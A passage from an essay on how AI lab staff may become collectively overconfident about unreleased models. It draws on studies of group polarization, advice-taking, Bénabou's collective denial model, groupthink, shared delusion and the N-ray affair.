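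The nearest equivalent at a lab is a claim such as "we are far ahead". These experiments did not test whether people also pick up a colleague's certainty about facts. A 1993 experiment by Paese and Kinnaly, which Cheng and colleagues discuss, came closer. People who saw the answers of a confident but inaccurate peer became more overconfident on the same test. But they also copied the peer's answers, so they may have gained confidence in the peer rather than in themselves. The difference hardly matters for a lab, because misplaced trust in a confident colleague would be just as harmful.

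### Less weight for outside opinions

Extra confidence is easier to correct if people still listen to outsiders. In *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller tested whether working together makes people listen less. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, 252 people estimated nine quantities related to US geography, population and commerce, either alone or in pairs after discussion. They then saw the estimates of another person or pair and could revise their own. In each of the two rounds, they could earn a $30 bonus, minus $1 for every percentage point of error.

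Pairs were more confident than individuals. They gave the outside estimate about 20% of the weight in their final answers, whereas individuals gave it about 32%. Pairs were marginally more accurate at first but lost that lead after the revision. Minson calculates that their final estimates would have been significantly more accurate if they had given the outside estimate as much weight as individuals did.

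Critics objected that pairs should give outside estimates less weight than individuals do. For a person working alone, an outside estimate is one of two opinions and deserves half the weight, while for a pair it is one of three and deserves a third. By that standard, individuals and pairs both gave outside estimates too little weight, and by about the same amount.

Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that two people who have talked from the start do not have two independent opinions. The pairs' first estimates had an average error of 40.4 percentage points, whereas averaging the estimates of two people who had never spoken gave an error of 34.4 points. To reach the right answers, pairs would have had to give an individual's estimate about 53% of the weight.

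Three later experiments with 799 students reproduced the difference between pairs and individuals and suggest a reason for it. Pairs gave outside advice almost exactly two thirds of the weight that individuals gave it, as if they counted themselves as two opinions. They seem to have overlooked the correlation between their two members' opinions. Pairs gave advice this reduced weight whether or not they had written down separate estimates before talking, although on the original kind of question, those who had written them down were more accurate.

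These studies tested only pairs, but counting correlated opinions as independent would be a more serious mistake in a larger team. Twenty colleagues who count themselves as twenty independent opinions would give one outside evaluator about 5% of the weight. If the colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their opinions are worth about two independent ones, and an equally well-informed outsider deserves about a third of the weight. Outsiders often know less about an unreleased model, which would justify giving them less than that.

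### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Group polarization occurs when a like-minded group moves to a more extreme form of its starting view after discussion. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people in Colorado meet in groups to discuss same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and global warming. The groups in Boulder, a mostly liberal city, moved further left on all three issues, while those in Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, moved further right. People's views shifted this way even when they stated them anonymously.

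Much of what they discussed was a matter of values, which evidence alone can't settle. But some disagreements, including part of the one over global warming, are about facts, and discussion that moves two groups in opposite directions on a factual question can't be bringing both closer to the truth.

Persuasive arguments theory, one of psychologists' two standard explanations for this effect, holds that people change their views because of the reasons they hear, and that a group that already leans one way supplies mostly reasons on that side. Suppose five colleagues each know three different reasons to think a model is a breakthrough, and all know the same single reason to doubt it. After they discuss it, everyone knows fifteen reasons in favour and one against. Each reason may be sound, and each listener may weigh it sensibly, but the group will still be overconfident if its members forget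 that five sceptics would have brought fifteen reasons for doubt.

The other explanation is social comparison, in which people's views can shift without their hearing any arguments. People like to think they hold the admired view at least as strongly as those around them. When they learn that their colleagues hold it more strongly than they thought, they move further in the same direction. If a team admires people who "take AI seriously", members may compete over how large an effect they expect or how frightened they are. Unlike groupthink, neither explanation requires a close-knit group.

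Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review concluded that social comparison and persuasive arguments both polarize groups, and that persuasive arguments usually have the larger effect. Heath and Gonzalez doubt this, because the people they studied rarely responded to arguments against their position. They also question whether "polarization" is the right word, since their participants became surer of a choice more often than they changed it. The distinction disappears when beliefs are expressed as credences, because someone who goes from 70% to 90% has become both more extreme and more confident.

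### When discussion improves judgement

Groups do very well when one member can show the others that an answer is right. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle that asked which of four cards they had to turn over to test a rule. It was solved by 9% of students working alone and 75% of groups of five or six. Staff can show which answer is right for many questions about an unreleased model too, for example by running a program to see whether the model has fixed a bug in it.

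On questions whose answers are harder to demonstrate, discussion tends to amplify whatever most people already think. Koriat (2015) had pairs answer perceptual and general-knowledge questions. Discussion made their answers more accurate on questions that most people get right and less accurate on questions that most people get wrong. The effect was larger than if each pair had adopted its more confident member's answer. Discussion should therefore help a lab on technical questions where most of its researchers are right to begin with. It is less clear that most of them start out right about a model's effect on the economy, which few have studied.

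Shared history can cancel the benefit of discussion. In four studies of pairs making estimates, Minson et al. (2011) found that reaching a joint answer through discussion improved accuracy more than exchanging numbers alone. Long-term dance partners were an exception. They both tended to overrate their own performance, and estimating their scores together made them no more accurate. A team judging a model it has spent a year building is in a similar position. Minson et al. also found that asking about the basis of a partner's estimate improved accuracy more than explaining one's own, as one would expect if explaining a view strengthens it.

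Which guesses people see also affects their own estimates. In *The Wisdom and Persuadability of Threads*, Engelhardt, Hendricks and Stærk-Østergaard (2020) collected 11,748 guesses of the number of dots in a picture. Some people saw up to nine of the guesses just before theirs, while others saw the highest guesses so far. When people saw the nine preceding guesses, their median guess was not significantly different from the true number, even for a picture with 1,097 dots. Those who saw the nine highest guesses greatly overestimated the number of dots in hard pictures. An internal channel where staff post only a model's most impressive results is closer to the second arrangement.

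### A simple model of the feedback loop

When colleagues influence one another, each person treats the others' confidence as evidence. A simple model illustrates how much this can raise confidence. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that 0 means a probability of 50%, 1 means about 73% and 5 means about 99%. Adding to the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio.

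Suppose everyone in a team has seen the same evidence, which on its own justifies log-odds of e. Each person also adds a fraction g of their colleagues' average, as if it were new evidence:

L = e + g × (colleagues' average L)

Since everyone has seen the same evidence, g ought to be 0. Suppose instead that it is 0.8 and that e is 1. Everyone starts at 73%. After one round of conversation each person has 1 + 0.8, or 1.8, which is 86%. In the next round they respond to colleagues who are now at 1.8, and reach 2.44, or 92%. The rises get smaller and L settles where another round would change nothing:

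L = e / (1 − g)

Here that is 5, or 99%. Nobody has seen anything new since the start.

Now give some weight, w, to an outside view with log-odds of o. The settled value becomes:

L = ((1 − w)e + w·o) / (1 − (1 − w)g)

With w at 0.25 and o at 1, the team settles at 2.5, or 92%. This outsider has no special insight and is simply 73% confident, as the evidence supports. They help because their confidence does not rise when the team's does. A sceptical outsider at 27% (o = −1) would bring the team down to 78%.

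| Influence of colleagues (g) | Credence with no outside view | Credence with an outside view (w = 0.25, o = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 92% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 1 | never settles, rises towards 100% | 98% |

When g reaches 1, a team without an outside view never settles. Every round adds another e, so even very weak evidence eventually makes the team nearly certain that a claim is true, or that it is false if the evidence is against it. If g is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

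The loop also magnifies small initial differences. Suppose one team's first tests justify 62% credence that a model is dangerous and another's justify 38%. With g at 0.8, the first team ends up at 92% and the second at 8%. The teams could then see each other as reckless or hysterical, although their evidence hardly differed.

Nobody has measured g in an AI lab, and 0.8 may be much too high. In the weight-guessing experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the two partners' claims differed by about 63 percentile points. The difference was 26 points among people who saw those claims and 9 among people one step further removed, so each step passed on roughly 35% to 40%. If credence spread at a similar rate, g would be about 0.4 and the team would settle at 84%. The comparison is loose because percentile ranks are not log-odds, and lab colleagues who respect one another may influence each other more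 than strangers do. The model also leaves out new evidence, which reaches a real team every week and can end the loop.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

A team can give outsiders little weight because it doesn't hear them, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble, or because its members have learned to distrust them, which he calls an echo chamber. Nguyen argues that contact with outsiders can end a bubble but can backfire in an echo chamber, where members expect outsiders to disagree and take the disagreement as proof that they were right to distrust them.

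Confidentiality prevents staff from showing an unreleased model to the people best placed to criticise it, so staff never hear that criticism. This can happen even if they don't think badly of outsiders, and most of them probably read outside criticism of their company's public models with interest.

Staff can turn their bubble into an echo chamber if they dismiss every outside doubt with "you have not used it". The reply is sometimes fair, because outsiders lack evidence that insiders have. But if staff believe that outsiders would be unimpressed whether or not the model was a breakthrough, an outsider's poor opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change their confidence. Release should settle the matter by letting outsiders use the model, but by then the staff are usually working with its successor and can say the same about that.

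Distrust can also grow without anyone encouraging it. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, had people judge which of two boxes contained more dots and then hear the opinion of a computer-generated adviser. Only some participants learned after each round whether their final answer was wrong. The others could still tell good advisers from bad ones as long as the advisers' errors were unrelated to their own, apparently by noticing which advisers agreed with them when they felt sure.

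Judging advisers by how often they agree with you fails when they tend to make the same mistakes as you, because agreement on a wrong answer then counts in their favour. Pescetelli and Yeung predicted that this would distort trust when people get no feedback, and it did in further experiments where participants' and advisers' judgements were correlated. Staff at an AI lab get little feedback on their broader claims about an unreleased model. If they judge people by agreement, they will come to trust colleagues who share their errors more than outsiders who could correct them.

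### Who joins and who leaves

A lab's average opinion can also change through staff turnover. Suppose 50 of a lab's 100 staff are 80% confident that its next model will transform science, and the other 50 are 40% confident. The average is 60%. Over two years, 30 of the doubters leave, and the lab replaces them with 30 people who are 80% confident. The average rises to 72%, although nobody has changed their mind.

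This makes collective overconfidence more likely, although it is not itself collective overconfidence, because nobody has influenced anybody else. Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, and the 20 remaining doubters have fewer allies and will voice a smaller share of the arguments.

People who think AI is overrated are presumably less likely to apply to an AI lab, and people who think it is too dangerous to build may refuse to. There appear to be no published figures comparing the views of people who join or leave AI labs with those of people who stay. Finance is a rough comparison. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people working in banking and trading were more overconfident about their knowledge of finance than students preparing for the same careers, who were also overconfident. The students had chosen the same field, so self-selection into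 it probably does not explain the whole difference. The work itself, or who gets hired and stays, probably contributes too.

Departures can push a lab's opinion either way. If people leave because they find the work too dangerous, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, the remaining staff will on average be less worried. If they leave because progress disappoints them, the remaining staff will be more confident in the technology. People also move between labs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with how OpenAI handled safety. This sorting may help explain why a much larger share of staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind, though differences in company culture could also explain it.

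Former employees are among the few outsiders who can answer the objection "you have not used it" by saying that they have used the model. Confidentiality agreements may still prevent them from describing what they saw, and their experience goes out of date once the lab trains its next model.

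## Why a group may want to believe: collective denial and groupthink

Colleagues can become overconfident through honest mistakes, such as counting one demonstration several times, or because they want a claim to be true. Staff at an AI lab often own shares in it, have built careers there and believe in its mission, so they have a lot to gain if its next model is important. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) presents an economic model of how such wishes could spread. In the model, people who have all seen the same bad news can end up denying it together, even though nobody pressures or persuades anyone.

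### Bénabou's model

A group works on a joint project in three stages.

- Everyone sees the same news about the project, which is either good or bad. Each person can accept bad news, or explain it away and remember it as good.
- Each person decides whether to put effort into the project. While they wait for the result, they enjoy or dread whatever they now expect.
- The project pays off or does damage, and everyone shares in the result.

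What a person receives depends on their own effort and on everyone else's:

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × colleagues' average effort]

Each person chooses an effort of 0 or 1, and choosing 1 lowers their payoff by c. The value of effort, θ, is high after good news (θH) and low after bad news (θL). The share α measures how much a person's outcome depends on their own actions. In a large company α is small, because one employee's work affects the outcome much less than everyone else's combined.

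Each person also gets a feeling worth s times the payoff they expect. Someone with an s of 0 gains nothing from denial. As s rises, denial becomes more tempting because it gives the person a period of hope. The downside is that they put effort into a project that isn't worth it.

People in the model can't fool themselves completely. Someone who always explains bad news away knows they do this, so they learn nothing from remembering good news. They estimate the probability that the news was good as q, the same as before any news arrived. Someone who normally faces facts can fully trust a memory of good news.

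### Why denial spreads in some groups only

Suppose the news is bad and a fraction x of a person's colleagues deny it. To keep the algebra short, we ignore any discount on future payoffs and any direct cost of denial.

A realist makes no effort. They expect (1 − α)xθL from their colleagues' misguided work, and that is what they get. A denier pays c and eventually gets [α + (1 − α)x]θL. In the meantime the denier believes, with probability r, that the news was good and that everyone will share θH. Subtracting the realist's total from the denier's gives the net gain from denial:

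D = αθL − c + s[rθH + (1 − r)αθL − r(1 − α)xθL]

The terms before the bracket are the material loss from the mistake. The bracket measures how much better the denier feels while waiting. Colleagues' denial, x, appears only in the last term, −r(1 − α)xθL. If θL is negative, this term is positive and grows with x, so each extra colleague in denial makes denial more attractive. The opposite holds if θL is positive.

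When θL is negative, colleagues who continue a bad project make its failure worse. This gives a realist more to dread, and so a stronger reason to ignore the bad news. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". When θL is positive, colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm still does some good, which makes the bad news easier to face. In Bénabou's banking examples, staff who keep issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession do their employer little harm, but staff who keep buying risky loans can bankrupt it.

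### A worked case

Suppose a lab has staked its future on a new model, and an important internal test goes badly. Effort means pushing on with the launch, which is worth 10 if the model is as good as staff hoped and −10 if it is not. Before the test, the chance of good news was 80% (q = 0.8). A person's own effort carries a fifth of the weight (α = 0.2), effort costs 1, and s is 0.25. The table shows one employee's total after the bad test.

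| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee faces it | 0 | −2 (dread) − 8 (damage) = −10 |
| Employee denies it | −1 (effort) + 2.5 (hope) − 2 (damage) = −0.5 | −1 (effort) + 1.5 (hope) − 10 (damage) = −9.5 |

Among realists, denial gives the employee 2.5 units of hope but does them 3 units of damage, so they face the news. Among deniers, it replaces 2 units of dread with 1.5 of hope. That improvement of 3.5 exceeds the damage, which is still 3, so the employee joins in. Both situations sustain themselves, although everyone is far better off in the first. Two labs with the same staff and the same bad news could therefore end up in opposite states. An employee who worked alone would face the news, because they would bear all the damage from their own mistake and lose 8.5 by denying it.

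A group can settle into either state only if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

and s lies in the right range, which here is from about 0.21 to 0.30. With these numbers the condition is 4 < 8, so it holds. If failure were worth −2 instead of −10, it would be 2.4 < 1.6, which is false. The damage that colleagues can do would then be too small to trap the group in denial.

Sharing evidence can end an information cascade, but it would not help here, because everyone in Bénabou's model has already seen the bad news.

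Bénabou also extends the model to hierarchies. Workers can lose their jobs if a manager misjudges the market, but a manager loses little if one worker is too hopeful. Workers therefore follow their manager's attitude to bad news much more than the manager follows theirs. A group already in denial refuses to listen to dissenters, because once everyone has committed themselves, a reminder of the bad news only makes them miserable. The same people would have been better off agreeing beforehand to protect dissenters, because denial helps people less when they expect the bad news to come up again.

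### Evidence for the model

The best evidence concerns individuals. In experiments that Bénabou reviews, researchers told people how they ranked on an IQ test. People underreacted to bad news and responded more appropriately to good news. The bias disappeared when the researchers assigned the ranks at random, which suggests that people distort news mainly when it reflects on them.

Evidence that denial spreads through an organisation is thinner. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied it in a firm or market, and relied on case histories and official inquiries. Somewhat stronger evidence comes from the housing bubble of the 2000s, when mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They risked their own money, so they were probably not just repeating what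 their employers said.

Wishful thinking can also spread more simply, when people mistake someone else's hope for knowledge. Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, ran two experiments with laboratory markets in which people bet heavily on outcomes they wanted. Other traders took these bets as a sign of inside knowledge and became too optimistic. A senior researcher at an AI lab might refuse to sell any shares out of hope, and a junior employee who hears of it might make the same mistake.

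### Does an AI lab fit?

Bénabou expects collective denial mainly in ventures that involve new and complex technology and are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, especially if people can't easily leave. Most of this fits an AI lab, except that experienced researchers can leave easily because rival labs compete for them. But even after they move to another lab, the value of their skills, and often of their savings, still depends on AI being important. Bénabou's model therefore gives more reason to expect shared denial about AI in general than about one company's prospects.

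The sign of θL is harder to judge. If a disappointing AI model is still a useful product, colleagues who overrate it mostly just work harder, and denial shouldn't spread. Bénabou notes that can-do optimism often helps a young company for this reason and becomes dangerous once the stakes grow. If a lab has signed computing contracts that only a breakthrough could pay for, colleagues who keep going increase the loss. If the AI model is dangerous, they increase the danger to everyone, including themselves. Bénabou's model therefore implies that staff should be especially tempted to deny that their product is dangerous.

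Many of them instead voice alarm, as in the Axios report and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

This alarm could be read as evidence against motivated belief. Frightened staff give up the pleasure of hope, and by speaking out they invite regulation that could reduce the value of their shares. In Bénabou's main model, people never treat good news as bad. He mentions one exception, "defensive pessimism", in which people who hate disappointment prepare themselves for the worst, but he considers it less realistic.

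Another reading is that hope and alarm both satisfy a wish to be doing something momentous. A model that could end civilisation would make its builders as important as one that could cure most diseases. The unwelcome news would be that the model is ordinary. Bénabou doesn't consider this wish, but his reasoning carries over if people take pleasure in importance as well as success. Denial would still spread only if it made the outcome worse when the model was ordinary, for example by leading the company to build data centres it couldn't pay for.

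If hope and alarm both count as signs of the same wish, almost anything an insider says will confirm the second reading. It can be tested only if it predicts which news the staff will resist.

| News about the model | If staff want only accuracy | If they want a good outcome | If they want importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than they thought | Accept | Resist | Resist |
| Powerful, and harder to control than they thought | Accept | Resist | Accept |
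| Powerful, and easier to control than they thought | Accept | Accept | Accept |

A company could test this much as the IQ researchers did, by asking staff for their probability estimates, showing each person a randomly chosen real test result, and asking again. If staff changed their estimates as much as the evidence justified after frightening results but hardly at all after deflating ones, that would support the wish for importance as an explanation. No lab appears to have published such a test.

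Showing the same transcripts to outsiders with no shares or job at stake would also help. If they became equally alarmed, the insiders' alarm would need no special explanation. Some of the outsiders should not be specialists in AI risk, because those specialists may also want their subject to matter.

For now, these insiders' alarm is fairly good evidence that they are not simply hoping for the best. It is much weaker evidence against a wish to be important, because alarmed and hopeful insiders both believe the models are extraordinary.

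### OpenAI under Ilya Sutskever

By the summer of 2023, according to people who knew him, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and then its chief scientist, believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was imminent. He had begun to spend half his time on safety, and he seemed to those around him both more excited and more afraid than ever. This account comes from an article in The Atlantic based on the journalist Karen Hao's interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces parts of the article.

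That summer Sutskever told a group of new researchers that OpenAI's core scientists would go into a bunker before the company released AGI. When one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant, Sutskever said they would definitely build one, because governments would want the technology and its makers would need protection, but that going in would be optional. Two other people told Hao that Sutskever often mentioned the bunker. The researcher also said Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture".

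The bunker remarks are well attested, with three sources. The religious language is one researcher's description of other people's beliefs, so we can't tell from it how many people held them. The researcher's surprise at the word "bunker" suggests that at least some newcomers did not. Ninety interviews are a lot for a piece of journalism, but interviewees remember a chief scientist's strangest remarks much better than an ordinary planning meeting, and an author has good reason to print them. Interviewees would have remembered the bunker remarks just as well if most of the staff had thought them absurd.

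The account also gives some reason to doubt that Sutskever was carried away by his own company. By mid-2023 he doubted that OpenAI could keep up its technical progress, and thought that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was slowing research and undermining decisions about safety. That November the board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman. Sutskever soon pleaded with the other members to reconsider because the company seemed about to fall apart, and Altman returned. Some employees had feared losing the chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars. Staff therefore had a large financial stake in OpenAI's success, which could be a motive for overconfidence about AGI but doesn't show that anyone was overconfident.

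### Janis's groupthink

Groupthink is a striving for agreement within a group, and strong leaders and close-knit teams are central to it. Irving Janis proposed the idea in the early 1970s to explain how able advisers had approved disastrous policies. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) recounts that he built the theory from four American failures: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up as his best example.

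Janis considered cohesion the most important condition for groupthink, meaning that members value the group and want to stay in it. Groupthink is also more likely when the group is isolated from outside opinion, the leader promotes a preferred answer, the group lacks methodical procedures, or members have similar backgrounds and views. Stress, for instance from an outside threat or a recent failure, also makes it more likely.

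Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of opponents. They put pressure on dissenters, keep their own doubts to themselves and mistake silence for unanimous agreement. Some act as "mindguards", shielding the group from unwelcome information.

A lab with an unreleased model meets several of the conditions for groupthink. Secrecy isolates the staff, and the leaders usually want to release the model or at least to believe it is a success. The symptoms fit less well, because staff who sign public letters and complain to journalists are not keeping their doubts to themselves, and the insiders in the Axios report disagreed openly about what to do. They did agree that the models are extraordinarily powerful, so any false unanimity would more likely concern the models' power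 than their safety.

Janis's theory has done poorly in experiments. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies and found little or no support for its claim that cohesion leads to groupthink. In some of them, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than those in other groups, perhaps because they felt safe enough to disagree. Leadership was a better predictor. Groups whose leaders pushed a particular answer generally discussed fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions. If the same is true in an AI lab, a chief scientist who starts a meeting by stating a conclusion is a bigger concern than a cohesive team.

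Later assessments of groupthink theory are harsher. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) describes an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held, and seven significant results went in the opposite direction. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first quarter century, and *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of its 24 variables. Aldag thinks the theory survives because it makes a good story. Commentators also tend to apply it after a failure, when it is easy to find symptoms in the record.

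The psychologist Robert Baron proposed a different revision in 2005. *Partisan Confidence Model for Group Polarization* (Rahmanian, Etesami and colleagues, 2021) describes his "ubiquity model", in which the symptoms of groupthink often appear without Janis's conditions. Members of an everyday group need only identify with one another, develop a shared norm and doubt their own ability to solve the problem. A new employee among famous researchers could easily feel such doubt. But if the symptoms are as common as Baron thought, finding them in a lab is weak evidence that its staff are wrong, because groups that are right often show them too.

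### The CERN test

A dispute over the Large Hadron Collider shows how little Janis's conditions for groupthink prove. Before the physics laboratory CERN started the collider, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN's physicists concluded that there was no significant risk. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) asked how a court should judge such an assurance and, as part of the answer, checked CERN against Janis's conditions.

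CERN seemed to meet the conditions for groupthink. Particle physicists formed a small, close community that an anthropologist had found dismissive of outsiders. CERN's leaders plainly wanted the collider to be safe, since CERN would have had very little to do without it. Johnson also found symptoms of groupthink. One physicist called critics "nuts". He also asked an audience at CERN to raise their hands if they thought microscopic black holes would be stable, and then joked that he was holding a laser. The two main papers on the black-hole risk were written entirely by people with ties to CERN.

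Johnson nevertheless thought the odds of disaster very slight, and the collider has since run for years without harming the planet. Critics who treated CERN's culture as proof that its physicists were wrong would have been mistaken. Similarly, if a lab's staff are close-knit, secretive and led by a believer, that is a reason to check the lab's claims, but not proof that the claims are false.

But the collider's record can't show that CERN's confidence was well calibrated. The Earth would very probably have survived whether the risk was one in a billion or one in 5,000, and if it hadn't, nobody would be here to discuss it. An earlier case shows that physicists can misjudge such numbers. Before another collider opened at Brookhaven, on Long Island, a team of four assessed the risk that it would destroy the Earth. On one set of assumptions, they put the probability below one in 5,000 and called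 this a comfortable margin. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out problems in their analysis. They thanked him, revised the figure to one in 50,000, and stopped trying to say what level of risk was acceptable.

Kent could do this because the team had put its reasoning in a paper that other physicists could read.

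## What research on shared delusion shows

The Brookhaven physicists revised their estimate when an outsider found fault with it, which people who share a delusion would not have done. "Delusion" is a clinical word, and nobody has published evidence that justifies applying it to the staff of an AI lab. But research on shared delusion, and on milder cases in which people confirmed one another's mistakes, suggests what conditions keep such beliefs going, and some of those conditions exist in labs.

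### Folie à deux

In 1877 the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described patients who had taken on another person's delusions. They called the condition *folie à deux*, or "madness for two". *Folie a Deux*, an article on a case in a medical unit, gives their three conditions:

- A more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive one.
- The two live closely together, without outside influence.
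- The delusion is fairly plausible and draws on experiences, hopes and fears that they share.

According to *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, the classic description assumes that the second person was mentally healthy beforehand and recovers quickly once the two separate.

Two diagnostic manuals of the 1990s, DSM-IV and ICD-10, kept much of this description and listed shared delusion as a separate disorder. The American manual DSM-5 dropped the separate diagnosis in 2013. Doctors who use it now diagnose the second person with ordinary delusional disorder if that person meets the criteria, and otherwise use a residual category.

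Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, reviewed cases published from 1993 to 2005. They found 64 and compared the 42 that met their criteria with 61 cases from an earlier review that went back to 1942. Social isolation was common, at 64% of the later cases and 84% of the earlier ones. Nearly all the later pairs were spouses, partners or close relatives, and only one pair were friends. The evidence for a dominant partner is weaker. Doctors described the second person as passive in only five of the 42 cases, though some may not have commented on it.

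The second person was often less healthy than Lasègue and Falret assumed. In the later cases, 12 of the 42 had another psychiatric diagnosis, and six of those 12 had schizophrenia. Arnone and colleagues suggest that contact with the first person may set off an illness that a susceptible person would have developed anyway. If they are right, we can learn little from folie à deux about how beliefs pass between healthy colleagues.

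Recovery after separation is also less certain than the classic description implies. Doctors treated only eight of the 42 people who had taken on another person's delusion with separation alone, and gave most of the 42 medication. Arnone and colleagues had found in earlier work that symptoms sometimes continue after the pair separate. Their review records treatments but not recoveries, so it doesn't show how often separation works.

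Case reports are weak evidence about causes. Doctors write up striking cases, and those who know the 1877 description will look for isolation. Nobody counted the isolated couples in which only one partner became deluded. If 60% of all deluded people who live with a partner were isolated, finding isolation in 64% of the shared cases would be little evidence that isolation helps a delusion spread. The review also left out cases that involved more than two people, so it can't show how a delusion might spread through a group the size of a research team.

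### What is left of *When Prophecy Fails*

The best-known study of a group with a false belief is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, had told her followers that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue them first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. When neither the flood nor the saucers came, Martin announced that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, the committed members believed as firmly as ever and began to seek converts, which they had hardly done before.

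Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' recently unsealed notes. He found that the group had sought converts for months before the flood was due. One of its leading members, the physician Charles Laughead, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954. According to the book, apparently none printed his announcement, but a magazine did in September. The group broke up soon after the prophecy failed. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically.

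The researchers also helped produce the belief they were studying. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual figure and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Outside, he asked Laughead to help him with his doubts, and Laughead gave him a speech about keeping faith. Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the light only after that.

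Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, had introduced herself with an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin took her arrival, and that of a second observer, as independent confirmation of the prophecy. This was a clear case of correlation neglect, because the same research project had sent both observers.

Part of the story is accurate, since members did act as if they still believed for several days after the prophecy failed. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally took back their belief in it, and they and Martin went on believing in messages from aliens. However, he also cites later studies of other groups whose predictions of disaster failed, and these generally did not find the burst of recruitment that Festinger's team had described. In one, a Bahá'í group lost members, conviction and enthusiasm.

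The case therefore no longer supports the claim that disproof makes a group believe more strongly. It does show that a group can quickly give up a prediction with a date while keeping the vaguer outlook behind it. Staff at an AI lab might likewise drop the claim that a certain model will automate their research by June, yet still believe that such automation is close. That can be reasonable, because one missed date may be only weak evidence against the broader claim. But if missed dates never make the staff less confident in the broader claim, they are not treating it as open to evidence.

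### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. The rays supposedly made a small spark or a phosphorescent screen slightly brighter, and observers judged the change by eye in a darkened room. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* estimates that 100 scientists and doctors published roughly 300 papers on N-rays between 1903 and 1906. When many other physicists saw no change, Blondlot and his supporters replied that these physicists' eyes were not sensitive enough, according to *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society. People at an AI lab can dismiss outsiders' doubts about an unreleased model in a similar way, by replying that the outsiders have not used it.

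One of the physicists who had seen nothing was Robert Wood, of Johns Hopkins University, who visited the laboratory in 1904. Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, reprints the letter that Wood then sent to the journal Nature. It describes four tests:

- Wood asked the observers to call out the moments when his hand blocked the rays. They never got it right, and they reported changes while his hand was still.
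- In the dark, he secretly removed the prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. The observers still found the bright and dark bands in the same places.
- He asked them which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed tiredness.
- A steel file that supposedly gave off N-rays made a dim clock face easier to see when someone held it near the observer's eyes. Wood secretly swapped it for a piece of wood, and the observer noticed no difference.

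Even three wrong answers in a row are strong evidence that people are guessing. Guessers would get all three wrong one time in eight, while people who could see the rays and were right 90% of the time would get all three wrong one time in a thousand. The likelihood ratio is therefore 125 in favour of guessing, which would lower a believer's credence in the rays from 95% to about 13%.

The hundred authors who had reported N-rays provided much less evidence than their number suggests. They generally knew when the rays were supposed to be present, and that expectation was enough to make them see a change, so another sighting was almost equally likely whether or not N-rays existed. When Wood changed the apparatus without telling the observers, they still reported what they expected to see.

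Wood's tests worked because they relied on the believers' eyes instead of his own, and the believers already had an answer to his failure to see the rays. The tests were few and informal, and Wood proposed a longer series in which the photographer would not know whether the rays were blocked. Several leading physicists had already failed to reproduce the effect, but support collapsed after Wood's letter, though Blondlot never accepted that he had been wrong. Hines cites the historian Mary Jo Nye, who found that the French Academy received only one more confirming report in the following years.

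Insiders can do a blind test on themselves. Jeng describes how a group led by the physicist William Fairbank measured electric charges on small metal spheres and found values very close to a third of an electron's charge, as quark theory predicted. The group then added an unknown random number to its data, redid the calculations, and subtracted the number only at the end. The new values no longer fitted quark theory or any other major theory.

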